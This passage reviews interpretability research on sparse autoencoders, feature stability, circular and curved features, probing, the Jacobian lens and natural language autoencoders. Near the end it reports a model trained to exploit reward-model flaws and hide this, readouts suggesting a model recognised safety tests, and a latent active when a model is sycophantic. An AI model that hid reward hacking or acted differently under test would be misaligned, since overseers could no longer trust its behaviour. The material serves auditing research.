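"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares eight sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, by moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some latents had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE, and adding them usually improved its reconstructions, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete. One such latent responds to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smaller SAE have a cosine of only about 0.3 with it. Adding other latents made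 the reconstructions worse, because the smaller SAE already represented the same information and the combined SAE counted it twice. These latents could still replace latents in the smaller SAE. Some of them resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, which suggested that the larger SAE had merged features.

To test for merging, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first. It had to reconstruct 49,152 vectors from 2,304 latents, and used about four for each vector. The vector for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. To check that such breakdowns made sense, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of a latent's parts, and it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. However, the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder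 vectors. The remaining 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, so the result is better evidence that latents share parts than that they consist entirely of shared parts.

Leask and colleagues explain the merging with a larger version of the blue square example. An SAE can represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which are active for each coloured shape. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, so only one is active at a time. This representation is sparser but contains no new information. The same could happen with propositions. A latent that responds only to texts saying that Greg lives in Italy might correspond to a direction that the model uses, or the SAE might have merged separate directions for the name, the relation and the country.

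Latents can also become narrower as an SAE is given more of them, which researchers call feature splitting. Leask and colleagues describe a small SAE that had a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. A larger SAE had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

Peng and colleagues explain splitting with a family of three features, "pet", "dog" and "cat", in which "pet" is active whenever either of the others is. If the SAE has only one latent for the family, it learns mostly the direction for "pet", and the latent is active for every pet. With two latents, the best solution is one for "pet plus dog" and another for "pet plus cat". Each text then needs only one latent, but no latent is active for all pets. With three, the SAE can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately, as long as two latents can be active at once.

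Peng and colleagues found this pattern in SAEs trained on a text-embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. In an SAE with 512 latents, the latent for the prefix "a" was active on 96% of the test items with the prefix "ab". With 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" was active on only 24% of them, and a separate latent covered most of the "ab" items. With 131,072 latents, the figure was back to 95%. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many latents at once as the largest one, so too strict a limit on active latents may have caused most of the splitting.

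In absorption, a general latent remains in the SAE but fails to activate on some inputs that have its feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a latent for words that start with L, alongside one for the word "lion". If the "lion" latent's direction already includes the part for "starts with L", the general latent can stay inactive on "lion", so one fewer latent is active. In the two-dimensional example, a "blue" latent with the encoder vector (1, −0.75) has strength 2 on the vector (2, 0), but strength 0 on the blue square at (3, 4). An auditor who monitors a general latent could therefore miss the cases for which the SAE has a more specific latent, even though the model represents the general feature in all of them.

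### Different runs, different lists

SAEs of the same size can also learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one, making the matched vectors as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same counterpart. For SAEs with about 33,000 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

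The share of latents without a match fell slowly as more runs were added. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in one SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So a second run may not find the same latent even if its interpretation is clear. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

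Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent reappeared across runs instead of the overall share. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a different seed. Here, to match, two latents needed only decoder vectors with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% in at most 5% of them.

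The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for the stable ones, and responded more often to word fragments and punctuation. Removing stable latents harmed the reconstructions and the model's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Instability is therefore less of a problem for someone describing most of what a layer does than for an auditor, who may be looking for content that the model rarely represents.

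The unstable latents may still reflect something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that they concentrate in fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and that the main directions of the region they occupy in one run also describe that region well in other runs. To see how this could happen, they made artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had generic directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Each run also found the plane, but the individual directions in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because a plane containing 20 features can be divided among latents in many ways that fit the data almost equally well.

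In GPT-2, the shared region is much less confined. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the latents use, was about 60% of the layer's width, compared with 80% for the stable latents. Different choices of directions within a shared region are therefore a plausible cause of the instability, but Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that they explain every unstable latent.

The stability of the list also depends on the kind of SAE. These are some of their results for the same layer of GPT-2. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has a learned threshold.

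| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Allowing more active latents makes a TopK SAE more accurate but less stable, as Paulo and Belrose also found. The blue square example suggests that stability falls because an SAE that can use more latents at once has more ways to rebuild the same vector. A penalty on total strength favors the way with the lowest total, whereas TopK limits only the number of active latents. Longer training improves stability up to a point, but about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

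High stability shows that the SAE is responding to more than chance. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, even though automatic methods could still produce plausible descriptions of many latents. But high stability does not show that the list is correct, because all the runs with a penalty share the same bias towards merged latents and could agree on "blue square" every time.

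### A theorem about uniqueness

These experiments don't settle whether a correct list exists for SAEs to find. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues assumes that every activation vector is exactly a sum f = Az, with at most K active features and no negative strengths. It also makes two further assumptions about the directions and the strengths.

Any two different lists of strengths with K active features each must produce different activation vectors. Formally, there must be a constant γ > 0 such that |Av| ≥ γ|v| for every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries. The limit is 2K because two such lists differ in at most 2K entries. The strengths must also be "rich", meaning that every set of K features is active together on some inputs, and that their strengths vary so freely that no finite number of lower-dimensional slices contains them all.

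Any other list of directions that describes the same activations exactly, and also keeps inputs apart, then has to pay for being different. It can never manage with fewer than K active features. If it has fewer entries, it must use at least 2K of them on some inputs. A list with the same number of entries and the same K must be the original list, perhaps in another order. (The theorem does not exclude longer lists that use K or more features at once.)

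The main step of the proof is to link each original direction to every direction in the competing list that is needed to rebuild it. By Hall's theorem, each original direction can be paired with a different competing one if every group of n original directions is together linked to at least n competing ones. Peng and colleagues show that this condition holds whenever the competing list uses fewer than 2K features at a time, so the competing list must have at least as many directions as the original.

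Richness rules out the merged list of coloured shapes. A single direction can describe every blue square exactly if "blue" and "square" always occur together at strengths 3 and 4, but not if the two strengths vary independently. However, real language is unlikely to be rich in this sense, because some features imply others. For example, no text should activate "dog" without activating "animal".

Peng and colleagues treat such families separately, and their result there is weaker. Suppose that "animal" has direction a and strength z, and that "dog" has direction d and strength w. For any number λ,

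za + wd = (z + λw)a + w(d − λa).

The right-hand side describes the same activation vector with a different direction for "dog", and as long as λ is not negative, both features are active on exactly the same texts as before. An SAE can therefore identify when "dog" is active, but the activations do not determine its direction. Similarly, if "Greg lives in Italy" is active only when "Italy" is, even a perfect search could not determine how much of the direction for "Italy" belongs to the direction for the proposition.

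In practice, SAEs have too few latents to include every feature, and they reconstruct the activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle for this case. An SAE with m latents, a suitable limit on active latents and a nearly optimal loss will recover the most frequent features first. It is certain to recover any feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features beyond the m-th most frequent. This guarantee can be weak. For example, if frequency falls with the square of a feature's rank, the guarantee covers only about 100 features, up to a constant factor, for an SAE with 10,000 latents, though SAEs recovered far more in simulations.

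The principle leads to three predictions, which Peng and colleagues tested on two text-embedding models using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. First, many features of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. For SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of directions in one model and 69% in the other had a match in all five larger SAEs. Second, SAEs trained on different datasets should share the features that are frequent in both. Across pairs of datasets, they shared 26% to 59% of directions, while principal component analysis, an older method that looks for the directions of greatest variance, never exceeded 15%. Third, large SAEs should recover general and specific features together. In tests on prefixes, places and species, the two largest sizes recovered features best at every level of generality.

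### Why the results differ

The 70% and 30% figures can be partly reconciled because they describe different parts of the list. Seventy per cent of 4,096 latents is about 2,900 features, presumably frequent ones. Paulo and Belrose's 30% comes from lists 32 times as long, in which rare features make up most of the entries. The shared percentage fell from 42% in their Pythia SAEs to 30% in their larger Llama SAEs, but the number of shared latents rose from about 14,000 to 39,000. This comparison is rough because the models were different, but both changes are expected under the recovery principle. Frequency cannot be the whole explanation, because Paulo and Belrose also found many unshared latents that were active more often than the shared ones.

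One-to-one matching explains little of the difference. When Paulo and Belrose let each latent match its nearest neighbour instead, the shared fraction hardly changed, and Gerasimov and colleagues report the same for their data. But Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to agree, which made their test stricter.

The cosine threshold of 0.7, which all three groups use, could also match latents that represent different things. Random directions in thousands of dimensions would fall far below it, but it still allows an angle of 46°. An equal mixture of two perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.707 with each of them, so a latent for "square" and one for "blue square" could count as the same feature. Comparing when latents are active should be less prone to this error, and by that measure Peng and colleagues still found that 60% of features in one model and 66% in the other persisted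 at every larger size.

The kind of model may matter more. Embedding models summarise a whole text in one vector, whereas the residual stream of a language model also has to carry whatever later layers need to predict the next token. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next. So far, the evidence for a stable set of frequent features in language models comes mainly from Gerasimov and colleagues, who varied the seed but mostly kept the data and SAE size fixed.

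### Days on a circle

Some contents seem to need more than one direction, although this report has so far assumed that each feature has a single direction, whether or not researchers can find it. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE latents with similar directions and examined what each group represented together. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group represented the days of the week in order around a circle, and another did the same for the months.

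Projecting onto the direction for one day does not separate all seven days. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are 51.4° apart. Projecting them onto the direction for Monday gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. Telling the members of each pair apart requires a second projection. The circle makes arithmetic easy, because going forward by n days means rotating by n × 51.4°, even past the end of the week. Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found that the models used them for such calculations.

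Many pairs of numbers look like a two-dimensional feature but aren't one, so Engels and colleagues define when a feature is irreducible. An irreducible feature cannot be rotated and shifted so that it splits into two parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might. It also cannot be split into parts that are never active together, as with breeds of dog. Points on a circle pass the first test because the horizontal coordinate restricts the vertical one to at most two values. Real data never fit these definitions exactly, so the researchers measured how close each group came.

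Seven points on a circle also resemble the pentagon in the toy model of superposition, where five separate features shared two dimensions. Perhaps "Monday" is a feature with its own direction, which overlaps with the other days' directions to save space. Since a single word rarely names two days, the interference would do little harm. A threshold would be enough to detect each day, because only Monday projects above 0.7 onto the Monday direction. However, saving space does not explain why the days appear in calendar order, since any other order would save just as much.

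Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the circle of days represents time continuously. If it does, late Monday evening should lie between Monday and Tuesday, as Engels and colleagues had reported. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that combined each day with 22 clock times. The time of day shifted each day's point in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the information about the hour lay outside the plane of the circle. Moving the activation halfway towards the next day hardly changed the hour that the model predicted, whereas an equally large movement outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

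They also moved the activation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer and measured the effect on later layers and on the output. The effect was small near each of the seven days and large in between, as if the model jumped from one day to the next. In nearly 33,000 excerpts of ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them. (Moving along the circle at a late layer gave a smoother change, but late layers are closer to the output than to the concept of a day.)

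Seven separate states fit the evidence for weekdays better than one continuous feature does. This fits the one-to-one claim more closely, since each day could have its own direction. The circle may still matter, because the model can calculate with the positions of the seven points. Circular order alone does not show that the model does so. Gupta and colleagues cite research in which statistical patterns in the training text produced similar shapes, and a case in which a model arranged concepts in a circle but did not calculate with it.

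### Curves or correlated features

Contents that vary continuously are harder to divide into separate states. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) describes a method for fitting curves and surfaces to activations. Applied to the names of nearly 30,000 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, it found a curve for time in Llama 2 7B. The curve bends through several dimensions, and adding vectors that trace it could make the model complete a prompt about a work's release with a chosen year. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) reports circles, lines and clusters for dates, durations and times of day, with similar shapes in several families of models. Adding noise to the dimensions that contain these shapes impaired the models' reasoning about time,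 while equal noise in random dimensions had almost no effect. The shapes also changed with the question in the prompt, so a direction that carries a date in one task may not carry it in another.

Researchers disagree less than it may seem about whether such curves refute the linear representation hypothesis. Engels and colleagues divide the hypothesis into two claims: that each feature lies along a line, and that activation vectors are sums of a few features. They reject the first and keep the second. In their version, each aₖ in the sum becomes a small set of directions, and each strength becomes a short list of numbers. Modell considers curves compatible with the hypothesis, because any feature that later layers can read from a curve by projection is still linearly represented.

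Peng and colleagues want to keep the first claim as well. They argue that one-dimensional features with correlated strengths are enough to produce a curve. Suppose a "1960s" feature and a "1970s" feature have perpendicular directions, and one fades out as the other fades in. If their strengths are cos θ and sin θ, the activation vector traces a quarter circle as θ goes from 0° to 90°, although each feature has its own direction. In the SAEs they trained on embedding models, small sets of latents reproduced curved shapes for dates and colours.

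SAEs would divide a curve among many latents even if the curve had no natural parts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes SAEs trained on points from a plain circle, on which no point is special. The SAEs lowered their loss slightly by covering the circle with more and more latents, each active on a shorter arc. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B also represent the curve of years with many latents, more than the curve has dimensions. Each latent responds to a limited range of years, and only the whole group captures the curve's shape.

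The two accounts make different predictions about where these ranges fall. If the model has separate features for periods such as the 1960s, SAEs trained with different seeds, sizes and texts should divide the curve at the same places. If the curve is the basic unit, the divisions should change from run to run while the curve itself stays the same, as with the unstable latents of Gerasimov and colleagues. A fair comparison would use the residual stream, allow enough active latents, and match latents by when they are active as well as by direction.

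Gupta and colleagues' method provides a separate check because it does not rely on SAEs. If years behave like weekdays, small movements along the curve should have little effect near certain points and much more between them. A similar effect along the whole curve would favour a continuous feature. In that case, the model could still represent "the song came out in 1975" by a position on the curve, but a direction through that position would respond almost as strongly to 1974. The single-direction condition would then fail for years, and any list of separate directions would depend on where the researcher chose to divide the curve.

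## How a direction is given a content, and what kind of content it gets

Dividing a layer's activations into directions does not establish what the directions mean. Researchers may give a latent a name that is too broad or that describes something the model never uses. We need to know what makes a direction represent anything before we can test whether it has a single content and whether that content can be true or false.

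### Three criteria for representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for whether a layer's activation vectors represent a property of the model's inputs. They do if they carry information about the property, if the model uses that information to perform its task, and if a vector could in principle misrepresent the property on some input. Harding takes the criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science and regards them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

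The third criterion is meant to explain failures. In one of Harding's invented examples, a model that classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical mislabels "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if the model's activations can represent a noun as a verb.

On some theories, information alone does not allow for such errors. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that for Dretske, a state carries the information that p only if p is true. If representing p were the same as carrying the information that p, no state could misrepresent. Harding's account avoids this problem because the information belongs to the whole set of activation vectors, while the error belongs to a single vector. For example, a direction that separates nouns from verbs on nearly every input can still be wrong about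 "waltzes".

*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the third criterion on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, and Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for beliefs. The 2025 paper also objects to defining representation relative to a task, because this makes the resulting claims less general.

Checking for misrepresentation helps to test whether a direction has a single content, because an unexpected activation has two possible explanations. If a direction labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" is active on a text about another bridge, it may have misrepresented that bridge, or its content may have been wider all along, such as "suspension bridge". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Harding suggests approaching it by looking at what the rest of the network does next. A misrepresentation leads later layers to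 process the input as though it had a property it lacks, which usually makes the model perform worse. If the direction causes the model to place the other bridge in San Francisco, it misrepresented the bridge, but if it helps the model handle the text correctly, the wider content is more likely.

### Testing for information and use

To test whether activation vectors contain information about a property, researchers train a probe to predict the property from them. High accuracy is not conclusive, because the probe may have learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to help detect this. The researcher gives every word an arbitrary label, so that "cat" might always be a 7, and trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that succeeds must have memorised them. If a probe identifies parts of speech with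 97% accuracy but also reaches 92% on the control task, much of its success could be memorisation. If it reaches only 60% on the control task, the activations probably make parts of speech easy to read.

A layer may also provide no more information than the word itself. Researchers usually check for this by comparing a probe on the layer with a probe on word embeddings, but the comparison can miss information the layer has gained from context if it has also lost information about the word. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) instead measures what the activations add when the probe already has the embedding. By this measure, parts of speech were accessible at deeper layers than researchers had thought.

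Chalmers points out that probing relies on the information in activations and gives little evidence of how the model uses it. To test for use, researchers intervene on the activations. Steering adds a direction, and ablation removes it, for example by setting a latent's strength to 0. Steering shows that later layers respond to the direction, though often at strengths that never occur naturally. Ablation shows whether the model relied on the direction for a particular input. If ablation has no effect, however, a second direction with the same content may have taken over the first one's role.

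A latent can be very active without having much effect on the model's answer. In one example from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, John says that he wants to be alone, and Claude 3 Sonnet has to complete the sentence "John feels". The two latents that most affected whether the model preferred "sad" to "happy" were one for a wish to be alone and one for sadness. The most active latents included one for "be" in phrases such as "want to be" and one for the word "alone", but these were less useful for explaining the answer.

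To test for misrepresentation, Harding proposes interventions that modify or correct what a vector represents. In the "waltzes" example, a researcher could shift the activation vector until a part-of-speech probe classifies the word as a noun. If the model then accepts the sentence, misrepresenting the noun as a verb probably caused the original error.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

There is strong evidence that the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet carries information about the bridge. Its strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated about 1,000 activations from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match), and the strong ones matched the label well. The latent was also active on pictures of the bridge, and it was the most active latent on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in each of several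 languages.

These results show that the bridge is usually present when the latent is strongly active. The researchers found it harder to measure how often the latent is active when the bridge is present. Chalmers also questions relying on Claude's own judgement of what a text or picture is about.

To test whether the model uses the latent, the researchers clamped it, holding its strength at a fixed value. When they clamped it at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Later layers therefore respond to the direction in a way that fits the label. But the latent never reaches this strength naturally, so ablating it on texts about the bridge would be better evidence of how the model normally uses it.

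At lower strengths, the latent also responds to similar bridges, other monuments and other San Francisco landmarks. *Scaling Monosemanticity* offers several possible explanations. Activation strength may reflect the model's confidence that the bridge is present or how closely something is related to it. Interference may have added noise, the SAE may have failed to separate neighbouring features, or the label may be slightly wrong.

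Most of these explanations are compatible with the latent having a single content. If activation strength indicates confidence, the content is the bridge, and if it indicates relatedness, the content is more like "similar to the Golden Gate Bridge". Noise would add no content. If the SAE merged features that are separate in the model, the latent would have two contents, but the model's own directions might each have one.

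Steering at natural strengths could help decide whether the latent's activation level expresses confidence, expresses relatedness, or is noise. An experimenter could take a text about an unnamed bridge, set the latent to the level it normally reaches for similar bridges, and see what the model writes. If the level expresses confidence, the model should be more likely to name the Golden Gate. If it expresses relatedness, the model should mention bridges and landmarks more often without mistaking one for another. If it is noise that later layers filter out, steering should have no effect.

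Other latents in the same model provide clearer examples of misrepresentation. One is active on many kinds of error in code, including a misspelt variable and a division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. When the researchers clamped it to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message for a nonexistent bug. When they clamped it to a negative value on faulty code, the model produced the output that correct code would have given. Another latent is active on functions that add numbers. When they clamped it to a high value on a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model output 3, with an explanation that the function returns a sum. In each case the model's output fit code that had a property the actual code lacked, or lacked one it had. The researchers caused these errors, but Harding requires only that misrepresentation be possible in principle.

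### Plausible labels for random networks

Nobody can examine millions of latents this closely, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels and then score them automatically. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether good scores show that an SAE has found something the model learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 latents from each SAE, based on the texts that activated each latent most. Llama was then given only the label and some texts with marked words, and judged whether the latent was active on the marked words.

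In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The random versions of the smaller models scored lower. When the researchers gave a word a new random embedding each time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance.

This control suggests that the labels come from information about the input word, which even a random network passes on as long as the word always has the same embedding. A latent in such a network can therefore respond to "roof" and receive an accurate label. The latent satisfies the information criterion, but the network has learned no task for which it could use the information.

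Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In the random networks, most latents responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained networks, latents depended less on particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they tracked something more abstract.

The result is therefore a reason to distrust average label scores, but a much weaker reason to distrust the Golden Gate latent. There is no reason to expect a random network to activate similarly on the bridge's names in Japanese and Greek, let alone on a photograph of it, and steering such a network would not produce coherent text.

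### Concepts, traits and candidate propositions

A latent that passes all three tests may still represent something that is neither true nor false. Chalmers sorts the latents from Claude 3 Sonnet by the kind of content they seem to have. Many correspond to concepts, such as "Rwanda" or "neuroscience". But the "sycophancy" latent is active when the model is being sycophantic. A person can flatter others without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept, so this latent may mark a trait of the model's behaviour instead of something the model represents. Chalmers adds that the model might have the explicit goal of being sycophantic, but the published results do not show this.

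A third group of latents might correspond to propositions. Chalmers's example is a latent for unsafe code, whose content could be "this code is unsafe". That proposition attributes the property of being unsafe to a particular piece of code, but the latent seems to represent only the property. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, features of this kind respond both to code with security vulnerabilities and to abstract discussions of them. An abstract discussion contains no particular piece of code for the proposition to be about, so "security vulnerability" describes the latent better than "this code is unsafe".

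The latent for code errors is a better candidate, since clamping it makes the model act as if the code were faulty. One could say that the position in the text supplies the missing subject, so activity at a given line would mean "there is an error here", much as "it is raining" is true or false without naming a place.

But this reading conflicts with single content. The direction is the same for every program, while "there is an error here" expresses a different proposition each time, true of one program and false of another. The property of being an error stays the same across inputs, but it is not a proposition. The latent can therefore be read as having a single content or as having propositional content, but no reading that gives it a single propositional content makes it stand for "this program contains an error". The position also stops supplying the subject when the model has to use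 the information at another position, for example to answer which of two functions was faulty.

Chalmers allows that some latents may correspond to whole propositions, perhaps "it is sunny", but considers it "out of the question" that every proposition has its own latent. He argues that the model more plausibly combines its representations of concepts, such as "Australia" and "hot", to represent the proposition that Australia is hot.

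Results from SAEs support this judgement. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, an SAE with N active latents had an even chance of including a concept that occurred slightly less often than once in N tokens. A proposition that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with roughly a billion active latents for the same chance, far more than the 12 million in the paper's largest SAE. A proposition that nobody has ever expressed could not have a latent, however large the SAE was.

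However, a model may represent something for which the SAE has no latent. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. The model may have directions that the SAE missed, or it may identify a borough by combining several broader features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. The evidence therefore supports Chalmers's judgement very well for lists of latents, but extending it to the model's own directions requires evidence that the model builds its propositions from parts.

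### Words from the Jacobian lens

Unlike an SAE, the Jacobian lens starts from a word and finds the direction that makes the model more likely to output it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, applies the method mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Suppose that one slightly changes the activation vector h at some layer and position. The change spreads through the remaining layers and alters the final activation vectors at that position and all later ones. A table of derivatives, called a Jacobian matrix, records how much each entry of a final vector changes for a small change in each entry of h. The researchers average this matrix over positions and 1,000 prompts to get a single matrix J for the layer. The model already has a vector u for each token in its vocabulary, which it multiplies with the final activation vector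 to get the token's score. The token's direction at the earlier layer is then

v = uJ,

and the projection v·h estimates how strongly h disposes the model to say the token, now or later. Averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one context. Because v measures what later layers respond to, it resembles a probe vector more than a representation vector, although the researchers also steer with it.

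In one experiment, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "soccer" was prominent in the readout. When the researchers replaced the soccer component of the activations with an equally large rugby component, the model answered "rugby". In another experiment, the model worked out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The readout contained "nine" at one depth and "seven" at a later one, though neither number appeared in the output.

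A single activation vector can therefore carry many contents at once. The researchers found up to about 25 of these word directions meaningfully active at a time. Together, these directions accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, so most of what the vector carries is outside them.

A direction's share of the variance is a poor guide to how much it affects what the model reports. The researchers took vectors for whole concepts from prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and split each vector into a part made of word directions and a remainder. The first part contained only 6–7% of the variance. When they scaled the two parts to equal size and repeated the swapping experiment, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials with the first part and 5% with the remainder.

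The method also misses some contents. Unless extended, it covers only those that correspond to single tokens. When the researchers asked the model to continue a passage in the past tense, it did so correctly, but "past" never appeared in the readout. The word did appear when they asked the model when the events took place. So the model can use a property without its name appearing in the readout.

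A direction may not have a single content, because the lens ties each direction to a word, and words can be ambiguous. The direction for "bank" reflects every context in which the model might say "bank", whether the text is about rivers or money. The content is also not propositional. During safety tests, the readout sometimes contained "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model recognised the test, but the words alone do not specify what is fake. A reader can combine "answer" and "seven" into "the answer is seven", but the readout only lists the words separately. A separate test is needed to determine whether the activations record which words belong together.

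### Sentences from a single activation vector

Natural language autoencoders do produce whole sentences (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). They use two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation vector in place of a word and writes up to about 500 tokens of text. The reconstructor has to recover the original vector from this text alone.

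The researchers first train the verbalizer and the reconstructor on summaries of ordinary texts, because without this step the verbalizer writes nonsense. They then reward the verbalizer for writing texts that let the reconstructor rebuild the vector accurately, and train the reconstructor on the same texts. The trained pairs explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the vectors, whereas always guessing the average vector would explain none.

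Some of the resulting explanations describe the situation in ways that could be true or false. In one test, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number. The model usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The explanations described even numbers as rewarded. The researchers edited the explanations to describe even numbers as penalised, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors and added the difference between the vectors to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit had not mentioned them.

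The explanations also contain false details. For example, they may name a king of a dynasty that the text discusses, although the text never mentions that king. Claims are more often correct when they concern the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recur at several positions in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the explanations for themes.

The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it may infer things that the vector does not contain, and it is hard to tell which sentences come from the activation. Good reconstruction shows that the text contains a lot of information from the vector. Paraphrasing the text or translating it into French hardly harms the reconstruction, so this information seems to lie in the text's ordinary meaning. But these results do not show that each sentence is correct. If texts about a dynasty usually mention a certain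 king, naming him could help the reconstructor produce a typical vector for the topic, even when the claim is false. Consistent with this, deleting false but relevant claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting irrelevant ones. Deleting true claims harmed it most, but the differences were too noisy to use as a check on single claims.

An auditing experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows the difficulty. They studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study of flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model had then learned to exploit these flaws and hide that it was doing so. The explanations often described its behaviour as exploiting known flaws, and sometimes named the Oxford study, although the text used to train the autoencoder never mentioned it. But the verbalizer started as a copy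 of this model, so it had learned about the study too. The activation might have represented only "chocolate added to please the reward model", and the verbalizer might have supplied the rest.

A comparison between layers suggests that the activations influenced the explanations. An autoencoder for a later layer, also started from a model trained on text about the study, produced explanations that described particular flaws but did not mention reward models. Earlier work with SAEs had likewise found features for reward-model flaws near the middle of the model but not at later layers. If the idea had come only from the verbalizer's training, we would expect it to appear in the explanations for both layers. A more direct test would be to start the verbalizer from a version of the model that was not trained on text about the study, and check whether the explanations still mentioned the study.

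Even if every sentence the verbalizer produced came from the activations, the method would not show that each proposition has its own direction. The verbalizer reads the whole vector and can combine its parts nonlinearly, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it does not reveal which part of the vector led to which sentence. The steering vector in the reward experiment comes closer to a direction for a proposition, but the researchers built it for one position in one prompt. To meet the single-content condition, the vector would have to carry the same proposition in other texts.

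### The strong feature hypothesis

Much work on SAEs has assumed, often without saying so, what critics call the strong feature hypothesis. On this view, a network computes everything by manipulating feature directions, and each direction has one meaning that people can understand. A long enough list of labelled directions would then completely describe the network. The hypothesis is close to the one-to-one claim, except that it does not require the meanings to be propositions.

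One objection is that the world may have no natural set of simple concepts for directions to match. "Dog", for example, covers many breeds, and nothing obvious determines whether a network should have one direction for dogs, one for each breed, or both. Another objection concerns variables that a network uses only for its own calculations. A program that repeats a step ten times has to keep count, but the count is not part of the input or the output. If a network had a direction for such a count, researchers would probably mislabel it if they looked only at the texts that activated it and didn't know the calculation it was used in.

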